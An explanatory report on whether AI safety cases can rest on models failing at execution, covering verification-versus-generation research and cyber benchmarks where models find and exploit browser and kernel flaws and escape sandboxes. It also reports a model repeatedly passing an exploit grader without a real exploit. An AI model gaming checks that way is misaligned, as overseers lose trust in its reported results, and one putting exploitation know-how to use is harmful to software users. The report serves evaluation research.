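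To refute premise 3, someone would have to get the model over the danger threshold with additional effort that a real attacker could also make. If the score is still rising when the testers' budget runs out, that is a warning sign that more effort may be enough. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that this model probably can't replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons, but questions one of the automated tests. In that test, the model could use up to one million tokens (the word fragments that models process), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people it was compared with had two to ten times the resources, and ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget.

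The most direct test of premise 4 is a human uplift experiment. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), each participant attempted a three-day laboratory process with either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT, and could start again after a failure. The premise would be false if novices with the model completed dangerous work, or a good proxy for it, clearly more often than novices without it, no matter how badly the model did alone.

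A person and a model can do much better together than either does alone. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* cites results on long biology questions in which novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o, an older model. A later OpenAI report gave GPT-4o's score without a human as about 0%, though the company may have changed the questions or the marking.

Tools can supply the missing part too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes experiments in which scripts written by a model successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. The person can also learn the missing skill through practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. Whether premise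 4 holds may therefore depend on which of these skills the harm requires.

Premise 5 fails if people still rely on a model's failure in an execution test after the model has passed that test, or after a new tool or partner has supplied the ability it lacked. Developers can try to forecast such changes. Anthropic found that Claude 3 triggered none of its hard tests for CBRN risks, but gave the model a 30% chance of triggering at least one within three months. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to state how long it is valid and what observed behavior would invalidate it. For a model that anyone can download, that period has no clear end because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, the developer can't effectively withdraw the model once people have copied it.

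### What would refute the defenders' argument

Premise A would be false if attackers had a strong model and the people responsible for the systems under attack did not. A developer's access restrictions can make this more or less likely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two forms of access. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations must apply to use Mythos. This arrangement favors defenders if they get approval and attackers can't get around the safeguards, but it favors attackers if they have a comparable model from elsewhere while a small software project is still waiting for approval.

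A growing backlog of unrepaired flaws would count against premise B, and attacks through flaws that defenders already knew about would refute it. Ben Asher and colleagues say that software maintainers are already "underwater" with reports. Acting on what filters flag poses a different problem, because it means blocking some users who have done nothing wrong. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its filters while it worked on reducing false alarms. If false alarms led a developer to let through requests that its filter had correctly flagged, premise B would fail for that filter.

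Premise C is false if attackers regularly have a working exploit before users have installed the repair. Ben Asher and colleagues themselves thought the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long.

The answer may also differ between kinds of attack. Anterola and colleagues estimate that widely available advanced models could add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, before counting any benefit to defenders. Nearly three quarters of that comes from common attacks such as phishing and ordinary malware. If AI helped defenders prevent all of that share, about $18 billion a year would remain, mostly from more skilled attackers. The figures rest on the authors' own illustrative assumptions, but they show why a developer using this argument should say which attackers it expects defenders to stay ahead of.

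## Whether checking and doing improve together as models grow

Premise 2 is that the model fails at execution and that the failure is real. When a model does well at recognition, this is easier to believe if the two abilities develop separately. If models that check work well nearly always do the work well too, a large gap suggests a faulty test, or a weakness that the next model won't have. Researchers have studied how the abilities relate mostly with mathematics, trivia and puzzles, where doing the task means writing an answer, so their results are only indirect evidence about laboratory work or persuasion.

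### When checking is easier than solving

A sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* also gives examples where checking is as hard as doing the task, or harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

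Checking a long plan is more like checking the diet than the sudoku. A reader may spot an impossible step, but a plan with no visible mistake can still fail because of something its author didn't know. Often the only full check is to carry out the plan. Preparation can make some checks easier. Wei points out that a program that is tedious to check by reading becomes quick to check once someone has written good tests.

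Language models also seem to be better at some kinds of checking than others. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) cites earlier research in which models did well at sorting answers into categories, but human panels or systems trained for the purpose often graded essays better than the models did.

### What a model gains from its own verdicts

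Song and colleagues measured the advantage of checking by letting models filter their own answers. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of the answers that a model *f* produces. A second model *g* rates each answer, and a rule *w* turns the rating *û* into a weight, for example 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in the average score after reweighting:

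gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*<sub>*g*</sub>)]) − *J*(*f*)

For self-checking, *f* and *g* are the same model. If 40% of its answers are right, and 52% of the answers it keeps after checking are right, the gap is 12 percentage points.

The generation-verification gap here is a gain from filtering, not a difference between two test scores. A positive gap means that the model's verdicts help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but the model may still check no more accurately than it answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same name for the distance between the accuracy a system reaches by selecting answers and the accuracy it would reach with perfect selection. Better checking narrows that distance, even though it widens the gap as defined here.

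A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap by dividing the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question and averaging the results.

Song and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on school and competition mathematics, drawing 128 answers to each question. For the smallest models, such as a Qwen-2 model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), nearly every method of checking produced no gain, even though the models got some answers right. In larger models, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute (the amount of calculation used in initial training) under some checking methods, such as asking the model to explain its judgment and give a score from 1 to 10. The researchers conjectured that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm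 of compute, but they saw no similar trend in the absolute gap.

The trend is weaker evidence of improved checking than it may seem. Suppose a checker always approves 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, on questions of equal difficulty:

| Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1% | 5.1 points | 5.7% |
| 40% | 51.6% | 11.6 points | 19.4% |
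| 90% | 93.5% | 3.5 points | 35.1% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but the relative gap grows sixfold because the answers get better. Better answers could also explain some of the measured trend. Song and colleagues got more direct evidence by having models check each other's answers. For a given answering model, larger checkers produced larger gains, but for a given checker, the gains shrank as the answering model got larger, presumably because its mistakes were harder to spot.

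A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is easy to check, but on four-by-four puzzles, filtering gave the three smaller Qwen-2 models essentially no improvement. It raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from about 9% to 26%.

None of the Qwen-2 models gained as much as one point on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Song and colleagues had expected this because they thought a model has either learned a fact or not, so asking it to check its answer adds little.

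### Facts a model can confirm but not recall

Davidson and colleagues found a gap between models' ability to recall facts and their ability to judge whether proposed answers were correct. To control what the models learned, they invented 150 facts, such as that a fictional drug cures a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. During training, they tested each model on the two abilities separately.

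Every model learned to confirm the facts before it could recall them. With too little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither. With more exposure, it could confirm the fact but not recall it. With still more, the confirmation and recall scores usually converged, though one of the smaller models kept a gap throughout.

Later training on unrelated facts damaged the models' ability to recall facts much more than their ability to confirm them. After training on a new answer to replace an old one, the models recalled the new answer but accepted both as true. A model can therefore recognize an answer that it no longer produces when asked.

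The researchers couldn't control what commercial models were trained on, so they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on facts with different amounts of public coverage: stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On better-covered and more recent facts, the models tended to be further along the same progression, from neither confirming nor recalling a fact, to only confirming it, to doing both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Its checking accuracy therefore averaged 84%, while a model that could recall half the scores and guessed on the rest would average 75%. This suggests that GPT 5.4 could recognize some scores it couldn't recall.

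Davidson and colleagues also report that the gap is wider in smaller models. Their comparison uses raw checking scores, and random guessing would score 50% on average. The last column below shows the expected checking score for a model that answers correctly on every fact it can recall and guesses at random on the rest.

| Model | Recalled correctly | Checked correctly | Expected from knowing or guessing |
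|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Five of the six models are within two points of the expected score. GPT 5.4 nano, which recalled nothing and checked worse than chance, has the widest raw gap, at 39 points. These averages therefore give little reason to think that checking is a separate ability, or that smaller models have a larger advantage in it. But the averages cover three very different sets of facts, and the basketball scores suggest that they could hide real advantages on some sets and disadvantages on others. The training experiment is better evidence that confirmation comes first.

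Davidson and colleagues suggest that there was no gap on Natural Questions because the models had seen those facts often enough for the two abilities to converge. This is a little hard to reconcile with the scores, since even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The explanation could still be true if most of the facts were either well learned or not learned at all.

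The results may also differ because of how they were measured. Filtering can only select among answers the model has produced. If the model gives the same wrong answer 128 times, filtering can't find a better one, even if the model would recognize the right answer when someone else supplied it. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, so both results could be correct. The distinction matters in practice because a user can bring candidate answers from elsewhere.

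### Models that produce better than they judge

*The Generative AI Paradox* proposed in 2023 that models can learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding a person would need. It hypothesized that if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will be clearly better at understanding such work.

The researchers tested understanding in two ways. The first was the selection test described earlier, in which both language models showed the predicted pattern on seven of the 13 datasets. The second was to ask models questions about their own writing. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a summary and then had to pick the summary that best matched its article. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often made mistakes, even though the researchers used only texts that people had judged correct. The researchers assumed that people would answer questions about their own writing nearly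 perfectly, but did not test this.

The experiments with images are less informative about gaps because Midjourney produced the pictures and other programs answered questions about them or matched them to descriptions. A difference between two programs doesn't show that either one has a gap.

Follow-up tests gave mixed results. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) had three models answer 905 trivia questions and judge other models' answers. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly but judged only 80% correctly, and GPT-3.5 had a larger shortfall, 79% against 62%. PaLM-2 scored 66% on answering and 70% on judging, but a judge that approved everything would have scored about 71% on the answers PaLM-2 saw, so its result is no evidence of skill at checking. Much of GPT-4's shortfall came from one weak model, Vicuna-13b, whose answers it judged correctly only 64% of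 the time, compared with 87% and 88% for the other two models' answers.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) matched the two tasks more closely in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They had a model write several answers to a question, then compared the score of a randomly drawn answer with that of the answer the model considered best. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random draw.

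That doesn't prove the choices were worthless. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model improved from 44.0% to 46.2% on school mathematics, a change too small to be statistically significant. Song and colleagues report that any single checking method improved their largest Qwen-2 model by 2.1 to 2.5 points. The gains that can be compared across the two papers are about the same size, even though the papers give rather different impressions of self-checking.

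### Later results: checking by solving

The mismatch between solving and judging persisted in 2025. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the better of two answers to problems that the models could solve. The models picked the wrong answer on 15% to 35% of these problems, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of these errors may be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem half the time will sometimes solve it once and then misjudge it.

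Even so, the models that were better at solving were also better at judging. When the researchers gave models the correct answer, their judging accuracy converged at around 95%. Good judges therefore seem to have been better mainly because they could work out the answer while judging, rather than because they were more skilled at comparing answers.

Models can also fail to use concepts they can explain. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply those concepts when classifying, generating, or editing examples. Because classifying is a form of recognition, these results don't show a clean split between recognizing and producing.

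The largest comparison is by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*. They used 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, as both solvers and checkers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Over all problems, better solvers were generally better checkers, but the relationship changed with difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with solving, with a correlation above 0.9.
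- On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where chance is 50%. On hard problems in the other two fields, it barely improved at all.
- On easy problems, checking improved sharply once a model could solve about 90% of them.

The checkers often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were checking. This goes wrong when the checker can't solve the problem. When checkers rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39% of the rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution.

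Checking accuracy also depended on which model wrote the solution. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. A checking score therefore depends partly on whose mistakes the tester used, and a model that easily rejects a novice's faulty plan may approve a faulty plan of its own.

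These models are now well behind the best, and checking also depends on reasoning effort. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can judge individual steps in difficult mathematics, moving gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised its score from 61 to 75 out of 100. Sampling several separate verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference. On the factual questions of Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, more reasoning barely changed recall. Reasoning can't easily supply a fact, such as a basketball score, that a model never learned. More reasoning also made GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

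Newer models can also notice a mistake and still give the wrong verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares how models and experts grade students' mathematics. The models tended to be generous when a solution had a plausible approach or a correct final result. In two of the published examples, the model named the student's key error but still gave too high a score. A tester who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the error.

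### What "scaling separately" can mean

The claim that checking and doing scale separately can mean that they improve at different rates, that one appears before the other, or that a single ability looks like two because the tests use different scales. Each interpretation has different consequences for a developer who relies on such a gap in a safety case.

Different rates of improvement are the hardest to establish because they depend on the units. In the earlier filtering example, raising accuracy from 40% to 90% shrank the absolute gap and widened the relative gap, with no change in the checker. A flat line is more convincing than a shallow slope because no change of units can turn it into a rise. On the hard reasoning problems in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, checking stayed nearly flat as solving improved. But an inability argument needs the opposite, with execution staying flat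 while recognition improves.

If models learn to recognize a task before they learn to execute it, a failure at execution can be real but temporary. In the clearest example, the invented facts, models that could only confirm a fact usually learned to recall it with more of the same training. Premise 2 could therefore hold for the current model but not for its successor.

Checking and doing can depend on the same ability but be scored on different scales, as in the ten-step example. In that case, a gap between the scores doesn't show that the model lacks a skill. For instance, a model that knows 45% of a set of facts scores 45% on recall but 72.5% on checking, if it guesses the rest and is right half the time. A modest improvement in the shared ability could then close much of the gap.

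These possibilities can overlap. Suppose confirming and recalling a fact both depend on how strongly the model stores it, but confirming takes less strength. Confirmation would then appear earlier in training and last longer as the fact fades, as Davidson and colleagues observed. After an answer is replaced, the model could recall the new one while still storing the old one strongly enough to confirm it.

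Testing several models can help distinguish these explanations. If both scores depend on a single ability, models with the same recognition score should have about the same execution score, regardless of who built them or how they were trained. If their execution scores differ by more than chance and differences in elicitation can explain, then execution depends on something that the recognition test doesn't measure. A developer could then try to identify it and test whether the model lacks it. Evidence that it does would support premise 2 far better than a large gap in one model.

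## Cyber: finding flaws and exploiting them

Cybersecurity gives more direct evidence about execution than mathematics or trivia does. Researchers can give a model real software with real flaws, and a computer can usually check whether an attack worked.

### From a flaw to a takeover

In a browser or an operating system, an attacker needs several steps to get from a flaw to a takeover. They first need an input that makes the program run the faulty code, and then they have to trigger the fault, which usually causes a crash. A crash proves that something is wrong, but it may only stop the program. The attacker then has to turn it into controlled access, meaning the ability to read or change chosen parts of the program's memory. With enough access, they can take full control of the program by making it run their own instructions.

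Even then, the program may be running in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a compromised program can reach. Browsers run code from web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over that part of the browser still has to escape the sandbox before they control the computer.

Some attacks take fewer steps. If a website never checks who is sending a request, one customer may be able to delete another's data straight away. Testers also differ on what separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. Some treat a crash as proof that the model has found a flaw, while others count it as a successful exploit.

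### The Firefox episode

In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, so Ben Asher and colleagues looked for something harder. They chose Firefox because it is complex and unusually well tested. The next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of the browser's old flaws, but its training data might have included some of them, so the researchers had it look for flaws that nobody had reported.

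The model reported the first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked that flaw and sent it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Over two weeks it went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. The reports included 22 security flaws, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

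*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers then tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found. The target was a cut-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file and copy its contents into another file, which the engine should not be able to do. A separate program checked the result, and the researchers had to tighten its checks several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

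Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of about 350 attempts, and five other Claude models never succeeded. The Opus 4.6 attempts cost roughly $4,000 and varied in the hints given about which code to examine. This result was the basis for Anthropic's statement in March 2026 that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them favored defenders but was unlikely to last.

On this test it lasted about a month, which limits how long a safety case could have relied on it. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that a new model had produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. They compared this with "two times out of several hundred attempts" for Opus 4.6, but gave no total for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for the model does, and it describes a test that differs a little from the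 one in March:

| | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Attempts | About 350 | 250 |
| Starting point | The flaws reported to Mozilla, with varied hints | Crashes in 50 categories, with five attempts starting from each |
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and some other defenses | The same engine, without the sandbox and other layered defenses |
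| Test of success | Copy the contents of a secret file | Copy the contents of a secret file |
| Working exploits | 2 (about 0.6%) | 181 (72.4%) |

The change of protocol does not explain the jump. Anthropic also reports a score for Opus 4.6 on the April version, where it fully succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, or two in 250.

Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, whichever category of crash the model started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In total, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. The increase from one flaw to four is much smaller than the increase from 2 exploits to 181. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so the gain in reliability probably matters more to them than the number of flaws.

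A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had correctly identified those two as the best candidates but spent its effort on them without being able to turn them into controlled access. With those two gone, it explored the others. If that is right, Sonnet 4.6 shows a clear gap between recognizing and exploiting the same flaws, and its good recognition made its results worse.

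Since both tests left out the browser's sandbox, neither shows that a model could take over someone's computer through an ordinary copy of Firefox. But Carlini and colleagues report separately that Mythos Preview wrote a web browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes. They also say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. That is close to the danger in the 2024 cyber template, whose example attacker is a technical non-expert. These are individual cases, so they show that the model can do this but not how often it succeeds.

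Another Anthropic test measures finding and exploiting flaws on a single scale. A model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on five levels, from a basic crash to full control. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the lowest two levels, a handful at the third and fourth, and ten at the fifth. Total crashes therefore more than doubled, while cases of full control rose from none to ten. Even for Mythos Preview, fewer than 2% of crashes led to full control.

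### Where models stop

A test that records only whether the final exploit worked can't distinguish a model that almost succeeded from one that never got started. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore splits exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model received a short description and the code change that fixed it, so it did not have to find the flaw itself.

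V8 has its own sandbox, which isolates the memory that a web page's code uses, and Lee and Brumley left it on. This sandbox is separate from the browser sandbox that Anthropic removed. A full takeover in ExploitBench means controlling a browser tab, not the whole computer.

A program grades each exploit, so no person or model has to judge whether a claimed success is real. For example, an exploit counts as reading memory outside the sandbox only if it returns a random number that the grader has just placed there. The grader repeats the check three times with a different memory layout, and the exploit must pass every time.

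Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier at least once in the main condition. The last column counts only full takeovers.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Controlled access inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
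| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is not very informative because the fix shows where the faulty code is. The models differ more in the later columns. None of the eight models that were publicly available achieved a full takeover, and only GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, took over the engine on 18 of the 41 flaws. Its largest drop came at the sandbox, which it escaped on only 21 of the 35 flaws that had given it controlled access.

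Gemini 3.1 Pro gained controlled access on 16 flaws and Claude Haiku 4.5 on none, so Haiku has far more of the safety margin that Clymer and colleagues recommend. A developer who looked only at the last column would miss this difference, because both models show the same inability there.

Lee and Brumley think the public models were limited by their reasoning rather than by the 300-turn budget, because failed attempts did not cluster at that limit. This is only moderate evidence, since a model that gives up early may just need prompting to continue. They tried reminding the models to continue, with mixed results, and GPT-5.5 achieved a full takeover on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software.

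Expert opinion about feasibility was not a safe guide either. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed another possible one and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out. However, the benchmark does not test whether an exploit would work on an unknown version of the software or whether an attacker could use it undetected, so the 18 takeovers are not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

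### A broader test with the defenses off

*ExploitGym* covers more software, with 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and other programs. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), each model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret. In the standard version, several security protections are turned off.

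Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 120 and Opus 4.6 15. These totals include only exploits that used the intended flaw, as judged by another model. If any route to the secret counts, Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 and Opus 4.6's to 36. The stricter count is better for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the looser one is closer to what an attacker cares about.

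Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or about 17%. That understates its ability, because the flaws were not chosen for being exploitable. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% of them allow a takeover in the standard version. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

GPT-5.5 scored much closer to Mythos Preview in ExploitGym, where it had about three quarters as many successes, than in the main ExploitBench condition, where it had none and Mythos Preview had 18. The tests differ in several ways, including their agent software and time limits, but the defenses are a likely reason for the larger gap in ExploitBench. Both models could often exploit a flaw in unprotected software, but Mythos Preview was much better at getting past the protection. For a safety case about attacks on real users, the test with defenses on is the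 better proxy task, though the easier test is still useful as an early warning.

### When finding was harder than exploiting

An older benchmark gives the opposite order. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which organizations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. They gave eight agents up to three attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | What the agent received | What it had to produce | Best score |
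|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The code and the running system | A working exploit for any flaw in the system | 12.5% |
| Exploit | The same, plus a report on one flaw and the check that the exploit had to pass | A working exploit for that flaw | 67.5% |
| Patch | The code and the running system, plus details of one flaw | A repair that stops the exploit without breaking the software | 90% |

The best scores came from different agents, but all eight did worse at detecting than at exploiting.

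Most of the reversal comes from how the researchers defined the tasks. Detect requires an agent to both find a flaw and exploit it, so an agent that correctly identified a flaw but could not exploit it would score nothing. In Exploit, the agent is told the flaw and only has to exploit it. The difference between the scores therefore measures how much it helps to know what to attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving agents part of the information, such as the general type of weakness, and success rose as they gave more. Providing only the type raised the total value of the flaws that the eight agents detected from $9,700 to $18,705.

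In the Firefox work, by contrast, a crash was enough to report a flaw. Opus 4.6 could also look for flaws anywhere, and nobody knew how many there were. The 22 flaws it found therefore don't give a success rate to compare with its two exploits in about 350 attempts, so the results cannot show that the model was more likely to find a given flaw than to exploit it.

Later results suggest that Opus 4.6 missed many flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's technology chief as saying that an early version of Mythos Preview identified 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. If all of them were in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it, Opus 4.6 found 22 of at least 293 flaws, or under 8%. Some may have been introduced later, and Opus 4.6 may not have searched all the code. Still, this rough figure is not far from the best Detect score in BountyBench, even though Anthropic described finding flaws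 as the model's strength.

The exploits differed too. Lee and Brumley point out that attacks on web applications usually take a single step, rather than the many steps needed to turn a crash into control of the system. In one BountyBench example, a user could delete another organization's project because the software never checked whether the user had permission. The successful repair added one condition to one line of code.

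The 90% score for patching is limited evidence that agents help defenders, for two reasons. An agent can only repair a flaw that someone has already found, and finding flaws was the hardest task. Also, a repair passed if it stopped one known exploit and the software still passed its tests, so some repairs might have failed against a different exploit. Refusals may also have widened the gap between the attack and defense scores. The agent combining OpenAI's o3 model with the company's coding software scored 90% on Patch and 47.5% on Exploit, but it refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time.

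### Did discovery improve as well?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because the older benchmarks were too easy to show a difference.

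Models' ability to find flaws was harder to judge because no benchmark was difficult enough, so Epoch AI counted newly published flaws of high or critical severity at 21 organizations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected defenders. But Anthropic had also offered those defenders up to $100 million in credits to use its models. More searching could therefore explain the rise, even if the new model was no better at finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

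Anthropic showcased Mythos Preview with a handful of flaws, but according to the startup AISLE, some small open models can spot several of them too. If AISLE showed the models the relevant code, however, it tested whether they could recognize flaws, which is easier than searching for them.

The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, was also unimpressed by Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a higher or more advanced level than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. But if curl had few flaws left, even a much better tool would have had little chance to stand out.

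Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that its advance in discovery on a fixed budget is uncertain. Its main advantages in discovery are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. Curl's maintainers also remarked that there were few false alarms. The number was low, but false alarms made up four out of five reports.

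### A working exploit as a check

The drop in false alarms comes partly from the improvement in exploitation, because a working exploit shows that the suspected flaw is real. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes why this matters to maintainers. Until a few months earlier, AI-written reports to open-source projects were mostly known as "unwanted slop". Anyone could easily produce a plausible report, and a maintainer then had to spend time finding out that it was wrong.

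A crash partly confirms a memory flaw, even without an exploit. Carlini and colleagues say all 112 Firefox reports described real bugs, because an automatic tool can confirm the memory error. But some of those bugs did not matter for security. A working exploit is stronger evidence because it shows what an attacker could do with the flaw.

In the earlier example of a codebase with 10,000 functions and one flaw, a model raises about 200 false alarms. Suppose the model tries to exploit everything it has flagged and succeeds with 44% of real flaws, roughly Mythos Preview's rate in ExploitBench. An exploit can't work without a real flaw, so a maintainer who reads only confirmed reports avoids all 200 false alarms. But this also filters out the real flaw 56% of the time, and a more skilled attacker might still be able to exploit it.

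This interaction is a problem for a safety case that relies on separate tests for finding and exploiting flaws. A model that gets better at exploiting flaws can also get better at finding them, because it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. Goemans and colleagues anticipated the general problem when they listed interacting abilities as a defeater.

Attackers can also skip much of the search by starting from a published repair, which shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave a user with few permissions full control. These results weaken the defenders' argument, because users now have less time to install a published repair before someone has an exploit,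 although a real attack also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Repairs were also slow to arrive. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired.

### Results from September 2026

OpenAI's Astra, for which an inability argument about cyberattacks in general already fails, went further on the same tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Under OpenAI's scoring, this means Astra achieved a full takeover on each of the 41 flaws in at least one of five attempts.

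Memory may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different old V8 flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On these, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The large drop from 100% suggests that memory had helped, although the newer flaws may also be harder. During this exploitation test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

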